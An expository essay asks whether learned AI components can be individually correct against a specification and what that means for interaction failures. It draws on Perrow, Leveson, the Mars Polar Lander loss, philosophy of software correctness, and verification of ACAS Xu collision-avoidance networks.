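# Whether learned AI components can be individually correct, and what this means for interaction failures

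## Accidents from failed parts and accidents from parts that work

Engineers usually give each part of a power station, aircraft or driver-assistance system a requirement. For example, a valve must close below a certain pressure, or a program must sound an alarm on a certain signal. Safety engineering studies how such systems cause harm and how to prevent it. Traditionally, it explains an accident as starting with a part that fails to meet its requirement. A bolt shears or a pump stops, and the damage spreads from there. The usual remedies are therefore to build a better part or install a second one as a backup.

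The traditional account of accidents does not fit two kinds well. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied accidents in which small failures combine, and the engineer Nancy Leveson drew attention to accidents in which, as she describes them, no part failed. Her description depends on each part having a requirement it can meet, which may not be true of parts that learn their behaviour from data, as most current AI does.

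### Failures that combine

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and set it out in his 1984 book, *Normal Accidents*. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, he writes that nothing people design, build and run is perfect, and that designers know this and add spare equipment, buffers and alarms. A *system accident* happens when two or more failures, often small ones, interact in a way that nobody anticipated and get past these safeguards. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells the book's example, in which each mishap has a backup but a person still can't get to an interview: the coffee pot cracks, the keys are locked inside, the neighbour's car has a dead generator, and a bus strike removes the last way to get there. If the designers anticipated how the failures would link up, Perrow calls the result a component failure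 accident, however many parts broke.

He holds that two properties make a system prone to system accidents. *Interactive complexity* is the potential for parts to affect one another in unplanned ways that are hard to see or understand. A chemical plant has a lot of it because engineers feed waste heat from one stage into another, so a fault can spread along a path no operator expects. On an assembly line, a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. *Tight coupling* means that parts depend on one another so closely that a change in one quickly alters others, with little slack to intervene. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot be delayed, its steps have a fixed order, and there is only one way to reach the goal.

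A system can be tightly coupled without having complex interactions, or the reverse. When a dam gives way, people understand what is happening because its interactions are simple, but they cannot stop it because it is tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. Perrow places nuclear plants high on both complexity and coupling.

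The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes how the accident in Pennsylvania began at about four in the morning on 28 March 1979. The pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped, the reactor shut itself down, and pressure in its cooling circuit rose. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, while control room instruments indicated that it had closed. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so the staff inferred it from the level in the pressurizer, a separate tank, which looked high enough. They feared that emergency cooling water would fill that tank completely, so they reduced the flow, and the core overheated. More than half of it melted, though the NRC reports no detectable effects on health. Perrow counts four failures, three of which had happened before, and judges that the staff would have handled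 any one of them easily.

Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will sooner or later have accidents that nobody can foresee. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in such systems, not because they are common. Component failure accidents are far more frequent, and he does not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as system accidents. Where the possible harm is extreme, he thinks societies should abandon the system, scale it back or redesign it. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept his two properties but find his conclusion too pessimistic. They agree that spare parts and extra safety devices add complexity, but argue that this kind of redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen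 its coupling, as air traffic control does by dividing the sky into sectors with few, controlled handovers. Whether Perrow's analysis applies to AI is also disputed.

### Parts that do what they should

The second account, Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), changes what counts as the start of an accident. It separates component failure accidents, in which one or more parts break their requirements, from accidents that arise in the interactions among parts. Leveson calls the latter "system accidents", a term she borrows from Perrow, but her class is wider than his. A less confusing name is *component interaction accident*, or *interaction failure* for short, meaning harm that arises from how parts work together although each part meets its own requirements.

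Her clearest example is an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave all controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. The catalyst happened to have just been added, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling flow, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents were released into the air.

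Leveson says that no component failed. The low oil in the gearbox was arguably a small fault, but the computer had instructions for that kind of fault and followed them. A more reliable computer, or a spare one running the same program, would also have frozen the controls.

The example rests on a distinction between reliability and safety. Leveson defines reliability as the probability that a part satisfies its specification over time and under given conditions. Engineers can establish a valve's reliability by testing it alone on a bench. Safety is a property of the whole plant, because the same valve may be harmless in one system and dangerous in another.

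Dulac and colleagues note in a footnote that Perrow focused on accidents that result from failures, whereas accidents can also result from working parts that interact unsafely. This is fair to his definition, which begins with failures, but a little unfair to his account of Three Mile Island, where he stresses that the operators received correct but misleading indications and did what they had been trained to do. Leveson's theory still differs from his because it allows for accidents without any failures, while his requires at least two.

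### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's other standard case is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on 3 December 1999 and never made contact again. An official review documents the loss closely enough to check the claim that every part worked. The lander transmitted nothing during its descent, so any cause can only be probable, but the review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the programme, had little doubt. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) traced the loss to the descent engines shutting down too early because the software was vulnerable to brief false signals.

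Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The first touch had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds, or the lander might tip over. The system requirements for the software, as JPL sets them out, came to this:

- Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander enters the atmosphere so that the load on the processor stays constant. Make no use of the readings until 12 metres above the surface (engineers later changed this to 40).
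- Test each sensor before use, and ignore any that appears to have failed.
- Treat two touchdown readings in a row from a single sensor as a landing.

The engineers then wrote a more detailed requirements document for the software alone. They carried over everything except the sentence that prohibited using the readings before the set height.

The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander still hung from its parachute. The jolt typically made the sensors send a brief false signal. From there the sequence probably went as follows.

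1. The false signal lasted long enough to cover two readings, and the software stored the value "touchdown" for that leg.
2. The signal died away. The stored value remained, because no line of code reset it.
3. About a minute later the radar measured 40 metres. The software tested the sensors, which by now correctly showed no contact, and marked them as healthy.
4. The software now had a healthy sensor, a stored touchdown and permission to act, and it cut the engines. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at 20 to 22.

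The readings came 10 milliseconds apart, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always trigger the fault. The board had results from two leg tests on the next lander in the series, run at temperatures like those on Mars. In each test, at least one leg gave a signal of 25 milliseconds or longer. This is good evidence that the fault would have occurred, but it cannot show that the craft was still working by then.

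Nobody caught the flaw before launch. Engineers had tested the software with a sensor stuck permanently on, and it had correctly ignored that sensor. They had also run a leg deployment with the touchdown code active, but the sensors were miswired because of a mistake in a drawing, and the engineers did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring. The flaw was discovered by accident during a test of the later lander, when an engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines cut out anyway. The fix was a single line of code that resets the stored value. A flaw like this, which is present all along but appears harmless until particular conditions occur, is called a *latent failure*.

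The engines obeyed their command. The false signal was a known trait of the sensors, and a component test had shown it two weeks before the engineers reviewed the touchdown code. It is harder to decide whether the software worked correctly. Dulac and colleagues say that the legs and the software "performed correctly", which is defensible if the software is judged by its own document. Read literally, that document required a shutdown after two consecutive touchdown readings from a good sensor, and that is what happened. But the software violated the system requirements by using readings from far above 40 metres, and the JPL board itself refers to software errors. Even in this textbook interaction failure, whether the parts worked depends on which document is used to judge them, and any definition of correctness has to account for that.

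### Training a neural network

The lander at least had documents to compare with its code, but a neural network is made differently. It is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its *weights*. Programmers fix the arithmetic that combines the weights with an input, but training sets their values.

Suppose a carmaker wants a network that takes a camera image and estimates the distance to the nearest pedestrian. Engineers collect *examples*, each an image together with the true distance. They choose a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong an answer is; the square of the error in metres would do. The weights start at arbitrary values and the first answers are useless. Training then repeats one step a very large number of times: compute the loss on some examples, work out for each weight which small change would lower it, and make those changes. If f is the network,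 w its weights, and each example i pairs an image xᵢ with a distance yᵢ, training searches for weights that make the average loss over n examples small:

average loss = (1/n) × [ (f(x₁; w) − y₁)² + … + (f(xₙ; w) − yₙ)² ]

Networks with the same average loss can differ greatly in their worst error. A network that is wrong by 33 centimetres on each of a thousand images has an average loss of about 0.11, and so does one that is wrong by 10 centimetres on 999 of them and by 10 metres on the last.

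A network may also do well on its training examples by memorising them. Engineers therefore hold some examples back as a *test set* and measure the loss, or the share of right answers, on those. The result indicates how well the network is likely to do when similar images come up about as often as they do in the test set. The *input distribution* is how often each kind of input occurs in a given setting. A good score on daytime traffic in a dry city doesn't measure how well the network does on a country road on winter nights, because the input distribution is different.

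A second network could take the estimated distance and the car's speed and output how hard to brake. Engineers can train the pair in two basic ways. In *separate training*, they fit each network to its own target before connecting them. The first network's target is the true distance, and the second's might be how hard good drivers brake when the distance is known exactly. Once connected, the second network receives estimates that contain the first one's errors, which may not have appeared in its training data. In *joint training*, also called end-to-end training, engineers connect the networks first, then adjust the weights of both to reduce a single loss, which measures only how far the final braking is from the braking they want. The number passed between the networks then need not be a distance in metres. It can be anything that helps produce the right braking. Engineers also mix the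 methods, for instance by training the networks separately and then tuning them together.

### The question

Leveson's description of an interaction failure assumes that each part has a requirement and meets it. The pedestrian network is a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour comes from fitting to data. It has examples and a loss, but these don't determine which answers are acceptable for every image a camera could take. This raises the question of whether a learned component can be *individually correct*, meaning that it meets its own specification on every permitted input, judged apart from the rest of the system. If it often cannot, there are two views of what follows for interaction failures. On one view, the missing specifications make matters worse than in conventional engineering. Where no document states what one part can rely on from another, a mismatch between them can stay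 hidden while every part scores well on its own tests, and an investigator can't trace an accident to a gap in a written specification. On the opposing view, training can remove the problem. If engineers train the parts together on the final result, a mismatch that spoils the result raises the loss, and training adjusts the weights on both sides until the mismatch no longer does harm, even if nobody has written down what each part must provide to the other.

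## What it means to call a component correct

The Mars Polar Lander's software satisfied the requirements in one document and violated those in another. It can be correct under one and incorrect under the other because correctness is a relation between a component and a *specification*, a statement of which outputs are acceptable for each permitted input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes Raymond Turner's view that a specification differs from a model in what people do when the text and the machine disagree. They change the text if it is only a model, but they change the machine if the text is a specification, because they have given the text "correctness jurisdiction" over the machine.

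A specification has two parts. The *precondition* settles which inputs are permitted, and the *postcondition* settles which outputs are acceptable for each of them. Write P(x) for "x is a permitted input" and Q(x, y) for "y is an acceptable output for x". A component c is then correct if:

for every x: if P(x), then Q(x, c(x))

When an input falls outside the precondition, the component can do anything at all and still be correct.

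In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) uses a small program to show how a component can be correct but useless. Given a number C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer proves that it meets this specification, enters 14, and gets 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. The program always returns 1 and the number itself, which satisfies the specification, so the proof is valid. Excluding 1 doesn't solve the problem, because −1 and −14 still pass. Requiring whole numbers greater than 1 leaves the input 7 with no acceptable output, so no program can be correct until a precondition excludes such numbers.

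Smith concludes that a "proof of correctness" establishes only what he calls relative consistency, meaning that two descriptions, the program and the specification, agree. When they disagree, the specification is as likely to contain the mistake as the program, and in practice people adjust both. Turner accepts that his own definition is an idealisation because people also revise a specification that turns out not to express what the client wanted. The encyclopedia describes a chain from intention to specification, algorithm, program and running machine, in which each level sets the standard for the one below. The lander's engineers went wrong near the top of that chain, by writing a software document that did not meet the system requirements.

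### Three claims about being right

People who say a component "gets it right" may be making any of three claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

- **This output is right.** For one particular input x, Q(x, c(x)) holds.
- **The component is right on every permitted input.** Q(x, c(x)) holds whenever P(x) does.
- **The component is right often enough.** If inputs arrive according to a stated input distribution, the probability that Q(x, c(x)) holds is at least some threshold, such as 99 per cent.

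A component is individually correct if its output is acceptable for every permitted input. Suppose the carmaker accepts any estimate within half a metre of the pedestrian's true distance. One accurate estimate is then almost no evidence that the next will be accurate. A score of 99 per cent on a test set of permitted images supports the claim that the network is right often enough under the test set's input distribution, but it also shows that the network is not individually correct, because at least one of its estimates was unacceptable.

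Being right often enough is close to what Leveson calls reliability, but the source of the errors differs. Valves sometimes fail because they vary and wear out. A trained network with fixed weights computes the same answer from the same image every time, so its score depends on how often it meets images that it gets wrong. Smith observes that people call a person reliable and a particular action correct, but hardly ever call a person correct.

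Investigators who want to classify a past accident as an interaction failure need only show that each part produced an acceptable output for the input it received that day. Leveson could say this of the computer at the chemical reactor without knowing how its program handled all other alarms. Engineers who want assurance before a system runs that no part will go wrong need to show that each part produces an acceptable output for every permitted input.

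### What a specification buys

In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) explain the value of specifications using a program that computes taxes. One component calculates a person's adjusted gross income, the income that counts for tax. Another calculates deductions, some of which depend on the income bracket, and a third writes the text of the return. A tax return is either right or wrong. If the program produced wrong returns for 2 per cent of its users, people would say it had a bug rather than praise it for being 98 per cent accurate.

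The first benefit is that engineers can reason about the parts separately. Let the income component have precondition P₁ and postcondition Q₁, and the deductions component P₂ and Q₂. If both are correct, the pair will do its job provided that two further conditions hold:

1. Every output that Q₁ allows is an input that P₂ permits.
2. Any results that Q₁ and Q₂ both allow are results that the whole system needs.

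An engineer can check these conditions by comparing documents, without reading either component's code. Interaction failures occur because one of the conditions can fail even when both components are correct, as the second did at Leveson's reactor.

Specifications also let engineers identify which component is at fault. Suppose a taxpayer's adjusted income is 48,000, but the income component reports 52,000, and a deduction is available only for incomes up to 50,000. The return will wrongly omit the deduction. The fault lies with the income component, because the deductions component correctly handled the number it received.

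The last benefit concerns repairs. Kästner and colleagues say that fixing a component should never make the system less correct, though it may expose a bug elsewhere that the old bug had hidden. For example, if the income component adds 1,000 too much and the deductions component deducts 1,000 too much, the taxable income comes out right, and fixing only one of them spoils returns that used to be right. The remaining guarantee is weaker but still useful, because the repair adds no defect of its own, checking each component against its specification can locate the other defect, and the returns are right once every component is.

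### Learning where nobody can write the rule

Kästner and colleagues argue that learned components have no specification of this kind, and that this is why engineers use learning. Their main example is a photo-captioning system. Nobody has a rule that settles which captions are correct, so engineers train models to imitate captions written by people. Human judges then rate the results, and may disagree. Even where everyone agrees on which answers are correct, engineers expect the model to get some wrong. They may be happy with 30 per cent right on a hard task and find 99 per cent merely acceptable on another. They ask how well the model fits its purpose rather than treating each wrong answer as a bug. The designers of the next component cannot tell from the resulting score what they can rely on in any particular case.

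This argument is strong for captions, but it covers two kinds of ignorance, and one can occur without the other. Smith distinguishes a specification, which describes the result, from a program, which describes how to get it. The specification for a milk round might be one delivery to each shop by the shortest total route, while the program lists every turn. People can lack the program and still have the specification. If engineers trained a network to factor numbers, it would have a complete specification, and anyone could check its answers by multiplying. Whether a learned component has a specification therefore depends on its task.

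The pedestrian network is an intermediate case. "Within half a metre of the true distance" is a clear standard that someone can check with a tape measure. But the standard depends on the actual distance in the street, and the network receives only an image. A small child nearby and a taller person further away can look much the same to a camera. If two scenes produce the same image but their true distances differ by more than a metre, no component that receives only the image can be right about both. So the carmaker can judge single answers, but it can't expect any such component, learned or hand-written, to meet the standard in every scene.

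Ordinary programs face the same gap between signals and the world, though their designers usually deal with it outside the program. Smith's main example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The people assessing the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. Smith argues that a proof of correctness would probably not have prevented the alarm. Designers base both the program and its specification on a simplified model of the world, and this model left out the moon's effect on the radar. A proof shows that the program meets its specification, but it doesn't check whether the model matches the world.

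The software at Thule could have been correct because its designers could define its job as a response to radar signals. The designers took on the risk that the signals meant something else. Engineers often train a component to infer what signals indicate about the world. That helps explain why its specification is so hard to write, and why the difficulty is older than machine learning.

### Whether a trained model implements a specification

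In *From Coding To Curing*, Angius and Plebe (2023) describe a shift from writing programs to "curing", meaning tending the data that a model learns from. They argue that what a trained model does depends far more on the choice of this data than on its algorithms, which do not comply with requested specifications. They also hold that such models are not *implementations* under any available definition that follows an intentional theory of function. They therefore conclude that we should evaluate the models' "experimental computational validity" rather than their correctness.

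An intentional theory holds that an artefact's function is whatever its designer or user intends it to do. A causal theory holds that the function follows from what the artefact is physically able to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with an app that blocks calls from call centres and then starts to block the owner's friends. On the causal theory, the app has acquired a new function. Most people would say it is malfunctioning, which agrees with the intentional theory.

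Under the intentional theory, the pedestrian network does have a function, because its makers intend it to estimate distances and can fault it when it does so badly. Designers, on this theory, also select an artefact's structure so that it can fulfil its function, and training is one way of selecting weights for a purpose. But the network lacks a text that sets out, step by step, how to turn an image into a distance. Angius and Plebe are right if implementing a specification means carrying out such a text. If it only means satisfying the specification, a network that factored every number properly would implement Smith's specification as well as any hand-written program, and it would be odd to deny that it was correct. Their argument is therefore more convincing for tasks such as driving, from which they take their case study, than for trained models in general.

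A related dispute is whether software can malfunction at all. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) distinguish two ways artefacts go wrong. An individual item *dysfunctions* when it does its job less reliably or less well than people can justifiably expect of its type, like a starter motor with a few missing teeth. An artefact *misfunctions* when it does its job but also causes harm that comparable products avoid, like a gas oven that cooks well but scorches the floor.

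All copies of a program are identical, so none can perform worse than the others unless the hardware is faulty. If a programmer means to multiply x and y but writes x + y, every copy will correctly add them. Floridi and colleagues conclude that a copy of a program cannot malfunction in either sense, and that so-called software malfunctions are errors in the design or specification. They accept only that a type of software can misfunction, in a loose sense, if it causes harm that a comparable type would not.

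One example from Floridi and colleagues comes close to an interaction failure. In 2008, a patch for the online game *EVE Online* used a file called boot.ini, the same name as the operating system's startup file, and several thousand computers would no longer start. They trace this to the game's engineers, who had not followed good practice on file names. But the harm arose only because two separate products used the same name, and testing the patch on its own might well have missed it.

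Copies of a trained network are also alike, so by the same account every fault in a network is a design error. In the x + y case, the designers can find the wrong symbol. But if the pedestrian network misjudges distances on wet nights, its designers may check the code, the loss and the choice of images and find nothing that was a mistake at the time. They can then either call the bad answer a design error, which makes the term mean little more than "bad answer", or accept that a component can go wrong without a design error.

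De Haas and Houkes (2025) argue in *Can't Software Malfunction?* that ordinary software can behave badly without any hardware failure or design error. Tracing every software failure to a design error, they say, presupposes that software is a self-contained unit through which engineers completely control a machine. In practice, software is too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and intermediate steps affect how it runs. When it behaves badly without a hardware failure or design error, they argue, there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed or who could have anticipated it. If they are right, blame can't usually be assigned as clearly as in the tax program, even when people write the program by hand.

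### Weak specifications in ordinary software

Kästner and colleagues themselves point out that working programmers almost never have the complete formal specifications found in textbooks. Most have informal documentation that covers part of a component's behaviour and leaves out side effects or memory use, and some have nothing in writing. This is the best reply to the view that learned components are a special case.

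More effort might not produce complete specifications. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator from a supplier. The contract requires an inside temperature of 3 to 6 degrees, a power consumption of at most 200 watts, a manufacturing cost under 100 dollars and a volume of half a cubic metre. But these terms don't exclude a refrigerator that flings out projectiles when someone opens the door. The precondition, which states when the refrigerator has to meet these terms, is just as hard to complete, because a customer might put a running toaster inside, turn the refrigerator upside down or unplug it. People who read such contracts fill the gaps with common sense.

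Since at least the 1990s, software engineers have studied how features that were developed and tested separately can behave unexpectedly when combined, which they call the *feature interaction problem*. In the standard example, from telephone systems, call forwarding sends a call to another number when the line is busy, while call waiting alerts the person who is already talking. Each feature makes sense alone, but they conflict if a customer has both, because each handles the same incoming call differently. By the early 1990s, telephone networks combined features and equipment from so many companies that developers could no longer foresee all the combinations.

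Kästner and colleagues also describe two plugins for WordPress, a program for running blogs. One finds the tag "[:weather:]" in a post and replaces it. The other turns the characters ":]" into a smiling face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it converts the end of the weather tag into a face, and the weather plugin no longer finds the tag. Both plugins passed their own tests. An author who knew about both could easily prevent the clash by running the smiley plugin last. But there are many plugins, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. Twenty plugins form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more.

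It isn't obvious how either author could have written a better specification. If each plugin requires the unaltered post as its input, nobody can use both on the same post. If each must accept a post that other plugins have changed arbitrarily, its author can't guarantee anything about what happens to the blogger's original text. The telephone case is easier because a careful reader of the two specifications could notice that both apply to a busy line and require different responses.

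Components are even harder to specify when they interact through the physical world. In a house with a heater, a ceiling fan and automatic windows, the components affect one another through the air. Kästner and colleagues note that a full account of how each one changes the room's temperature might need the physics of airflow, the layout of the house and the behaviour of the other devices. Engineers build such systems without writing that specification.

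Such systems still work most of the time, partly because engineers plan for conflicts they can't list. Some engineers keep components apart, as Android does by largely preventing apps from reading one another's files. Others choose a default rule in advance. In a car, cruise control, emergency braking and the map may each output a different speed, and designers can make the car use the lowest. This rule doesn't require a complete specification of the three components, so it would work equally well if one of them were a trained network. But it does require the designers to know which option is safer, and that is less clear in some other conflicts.

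### Writing a specification on demand

Kästner and colleagues see an important difference in that the makers of an ordinary component can, at least in principle, produce a specification when a dispute arises. They can then use it to assign blame, or renegotiate it with the people who rely on the component. The telephone company can decide that forwarding takes priority on a busy line, and that rule settles every future call because the equipment can detect a busy line. The lander's engineers could likewise write a rule for the stored touchdown signal.

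Now suppose the pedestrian network reacts to a person's reflection in a shop window. Its makers can say that it should ignore reflections, so they can call this output wrong. But their rule is about streets, not images, and working out which images contain reflections is the same kind of problem they gave the network. They can add examples of reflections and retrain it, but this changes weights that its other answers also depend on, so they must recheck those answers.

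Whether a component can be fully specified depends on its task, not on whether it was learned. The makers of a network that factors numbers can write a full specification, while the makers of the home heating system can't, even if they wrote every line of code themselves. Kästner and colleagues are therefore right to treat the difference between learned components and ordinary software as one of degree and to deny that the problem is fundamentally new. The difference is still large, because engineers turn to learning mostly when nobody can write the rule. For those components, they lose much of what the tax program offered: they can't check from documents whether two parts fit, they may be unable to identify a part at fault for a bad result, and a repair may change answers that were right.

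Engineers can often still write a *partial specification*, which constrains some outputs or some inputs and leaves the rest open. Kästner and colleagues mention fairness requirements, some of which people can state formally. For the pedestrian network, the carmaker could require that no estimate is negative, or that a very slight change in an image's brightness never changes the estimate by more than ten centimetres. These requirements involve only images and numbers, so engineers can try to prove that the network meets them on every permitted input. Such a proof wouldn't show that any of the estimates are accurate.

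## Which specifications a neural network can be checked against

Engineers can already prove that trained networks meet some requirements. The networks they have studied most come from ACAS Xu, a system for keeping unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that ACAS Xu's designers first computed a table of more than two gigabytes that maps sensor measurements to advice. That may be too much for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes.

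Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The choice of network depends on the previous advice and on how soon the two aircraft could be at the same altitude. The network scores five options: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

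The table is almost a complete specification for these networks. For any situation it lists, an engineer can look up the right advice and compare it with the network's. But the table covers separate points, whereas the networks accept every value in between, and Katz and colleagues report that a network can sometimes do better than the table. Exact agreement is therefore the wrong standard. They checked ten separate properties instead, each with a precondition and a postcondition. Property 3, for example, concerns an intruder straight ahead:

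- **Precondition:** the intruder is roughly 460 to 550 metres away, within about 3.5 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the drone, and both aircraft are travelling at about 290 metres per second or more.
- **Postcondition:** "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

### How a proof works

Testing can't cover every combination of five continuous measurements. Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, instead searches for a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition but breaks the postcondition. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every permitted input.

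The search relies on the simple arithmetic inside these networks, each of which has 300 nodes. A node adds up weighted numbers from the previous layer to get a total z. If z is positive, the node is active and passes on z. Otherwise it is inactive and passes on 0. If one assumes a state for every node, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Looking for a counterexample then means solving a set of linear inequalities, which a standard algorithm called the simplex method can do.

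For example, a two-node network with output y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) can be checked against the specification that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. A counterexample would be an x in that range for which y > 1.

1. If only the first node is active, y = x, so x would have to be greater than 1. The precondition excludes this.
2. If only the second node is active, y = −x, so x would have to be less than −1. The precondition excludes this too.
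3. If both nodes are in the same state, x must be 0, and so y is 0.

These cases cover every x in the range, so the claim holds for all of them.

With 300 nodes there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to list. Reluplex avoids most of them by calculating upper and lower bounds for each node. A node whose total is positive throughout the region must be active. For the remaining nodes, it tries values and repairs those that conflict with max(0, z). It considers a node's two states separately only after repairing that node five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about a tenth of the nodes this way, the bounds determined the states of all the others. Some cases are still extremely slow, and because the problem is NP-complete, no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

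Six of the ten properties, including property 3, held on every network Katz and colleagues tested them on. The program took about four and a half days of computing to show that another property held on 41 of the 45 networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. It also ran out of time on property 7, which requires that one of the networks never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large.

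Two properties failed, with different consequences. Reluplex found an input that violated property 8 and for which the network's output differed from the table's. Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address this. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but this turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. In Turner's terms, property 8 had jurisdiction over the network and property 2 did not.

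Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee that its proofs are sound. Apart from that, the networks are individually correct with respect to the proved properties, so learned components can have specifications and meet them.

### Whether the aircraft stay apart

None of the ten properties says that the aircraft must not collide. Each concerns a single output, whereas a collision depends on a series of outputs and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and the moving aircraft together. They counted any approach within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally, with no vertical separation left, as a near mid-air collision. Their assumptions favour the system:

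- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
- The drone also keeps a constant speed, and its advice can change once a second.
- A weak turn is exactly 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn exactly 3.
- The sensors make no errors.
- The drone follows all advice immediately and exactly.

Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to check. They then divided the collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier and ran the networks to find out which of those positions would have produced the advice that led to the collision. They repeated this until they ran out of earlier positions or got back to a starting point, with the aircraft more than 18.5 kilometres apart. If the earlier positions run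 out for every group, the rounded system is safe.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding, the aircraft collided under the original networks too. In one encounter, a slow drone meets a fast intruder. The networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the drone can't move out of the way in time. In another, the intruder comes from behind, and the drone is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turn it back.

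Many of the collisions involved a slow drone, so Bak and Tran tried again with the drone's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second (about 305 to 366 metres per second). They proved this system safe after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers only the rounded system, so the original networks could still fail in that range. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found another collision with the original networks.

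Random simulation makes the system look much better. Bak and Tran simulated encounters spread evenly over the operating range, under the same assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, about one encounter in 88,000 ended in a collision on average. In 150 million such encounters, every drone that collided was flying at 452 feet per second or slower, but the backward search found a collision at 882. So the system could pass a demanding test of how often it is right and still steer a drone into an aircraft the drone would otherwise have missed.

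The slow drone's collision looks like an interaction failure, because the networks command a turn at the earliest moment the design allows. Bak and Tran suggest extending the system's range as one remedy, which would change what the designers require of the networks. The encounter from behind looks more like bad advice, but even with this much written down, it is unclear whether the networks failed. That depends on what the table recommends in that situation, and Bak and Tran analysed only the networks. If the table recommends the same turn, the networks reproduced it faithfully, and the mistake was to accept the table.

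### Partial specifications and the reach of proof

Most networks have no table to reproduce, but engineers can still require *robustness*, meaning that a small change to an input makes only a small change to the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define it for a network f around a particular input x̂:

for every x: if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

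The double bars denote distance, and ε and δ are small constants. If x̂ is a photograph, no change to its pixels of size ε or less may move the output by more than δ. Katz and colleagues tested a version of this on one ACAS Xu network, around five arbitrary inputs. The advice stayed the same around three of them for every size of change they tried, but the larger changes could alter it around the other two.

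Robustness is a weak requirement, because a network that places every pedestrian at 20 metres is robust. A proof of robustness around one photograph also doesn't establish robustness around another. To cover all realistic photographs, engineers would need a precise definition of "realistic", which Cordeiro and colleagues point out nobody has for most tasks. The usual substitute is to check a small region around each training example, which leaves out the inputs between those regions.

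Other partial specifications compare several runs of the same model. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, use the example of a bank's model for screening loan applicants. If the rule is that nobody without an income gets a loan, the bank can check it on one applicant at a time. But suppose the rule is that an applicant who doesn't get a loan still shouldn't get one if their income falls. Checking this takes two runs, one for each income, so Christakis and colleagues call it a 2-safety property. In general, a *k-safety property* takes k runs to check. If x′ is the same applicant as x with a lower income, and c is the model, the loan rule is:

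for every such x and x′: if c(x) = deny, then c(x′) = deny

Suppose the model denies a loan to an applicant who earns 40,000 but grants it to the same applicant on 30,000. This breaks the rule that a higher income should never hurt an applicant. At least one of the decisions must be wrong, but the rule doesn't determine which, because the applicant might deserve the loan in both cases or in neither. Following the rule doesn't show that the decisions are right either, since a model that denies every applicant also follows it.

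Many robustness and fairness requirements are also 2-safety properties. For example, changing only a defendant's race must not change the predicted risk of reoffending. Christakis and colleagues wrote rules of this kind for eight trained models and generated inputs to look for violations. They found violations in 33 of the 52 combinations of rule and model. The other 19 may also have violations, because the researchers tested the models but did not prove that they follow the rules.

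Neural networks can often break even obvious rules when nobody builds those rules into the training. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes six models that label objects in videos of road traffic. The researchers checked the models' predictions against 243 logical rules about which labels can go together, such as the rule that a traffic light can't be both red and green. At least 89 per cent of the predictions broke a rule, whatever confidence threshold the researchers set for accepting a label.

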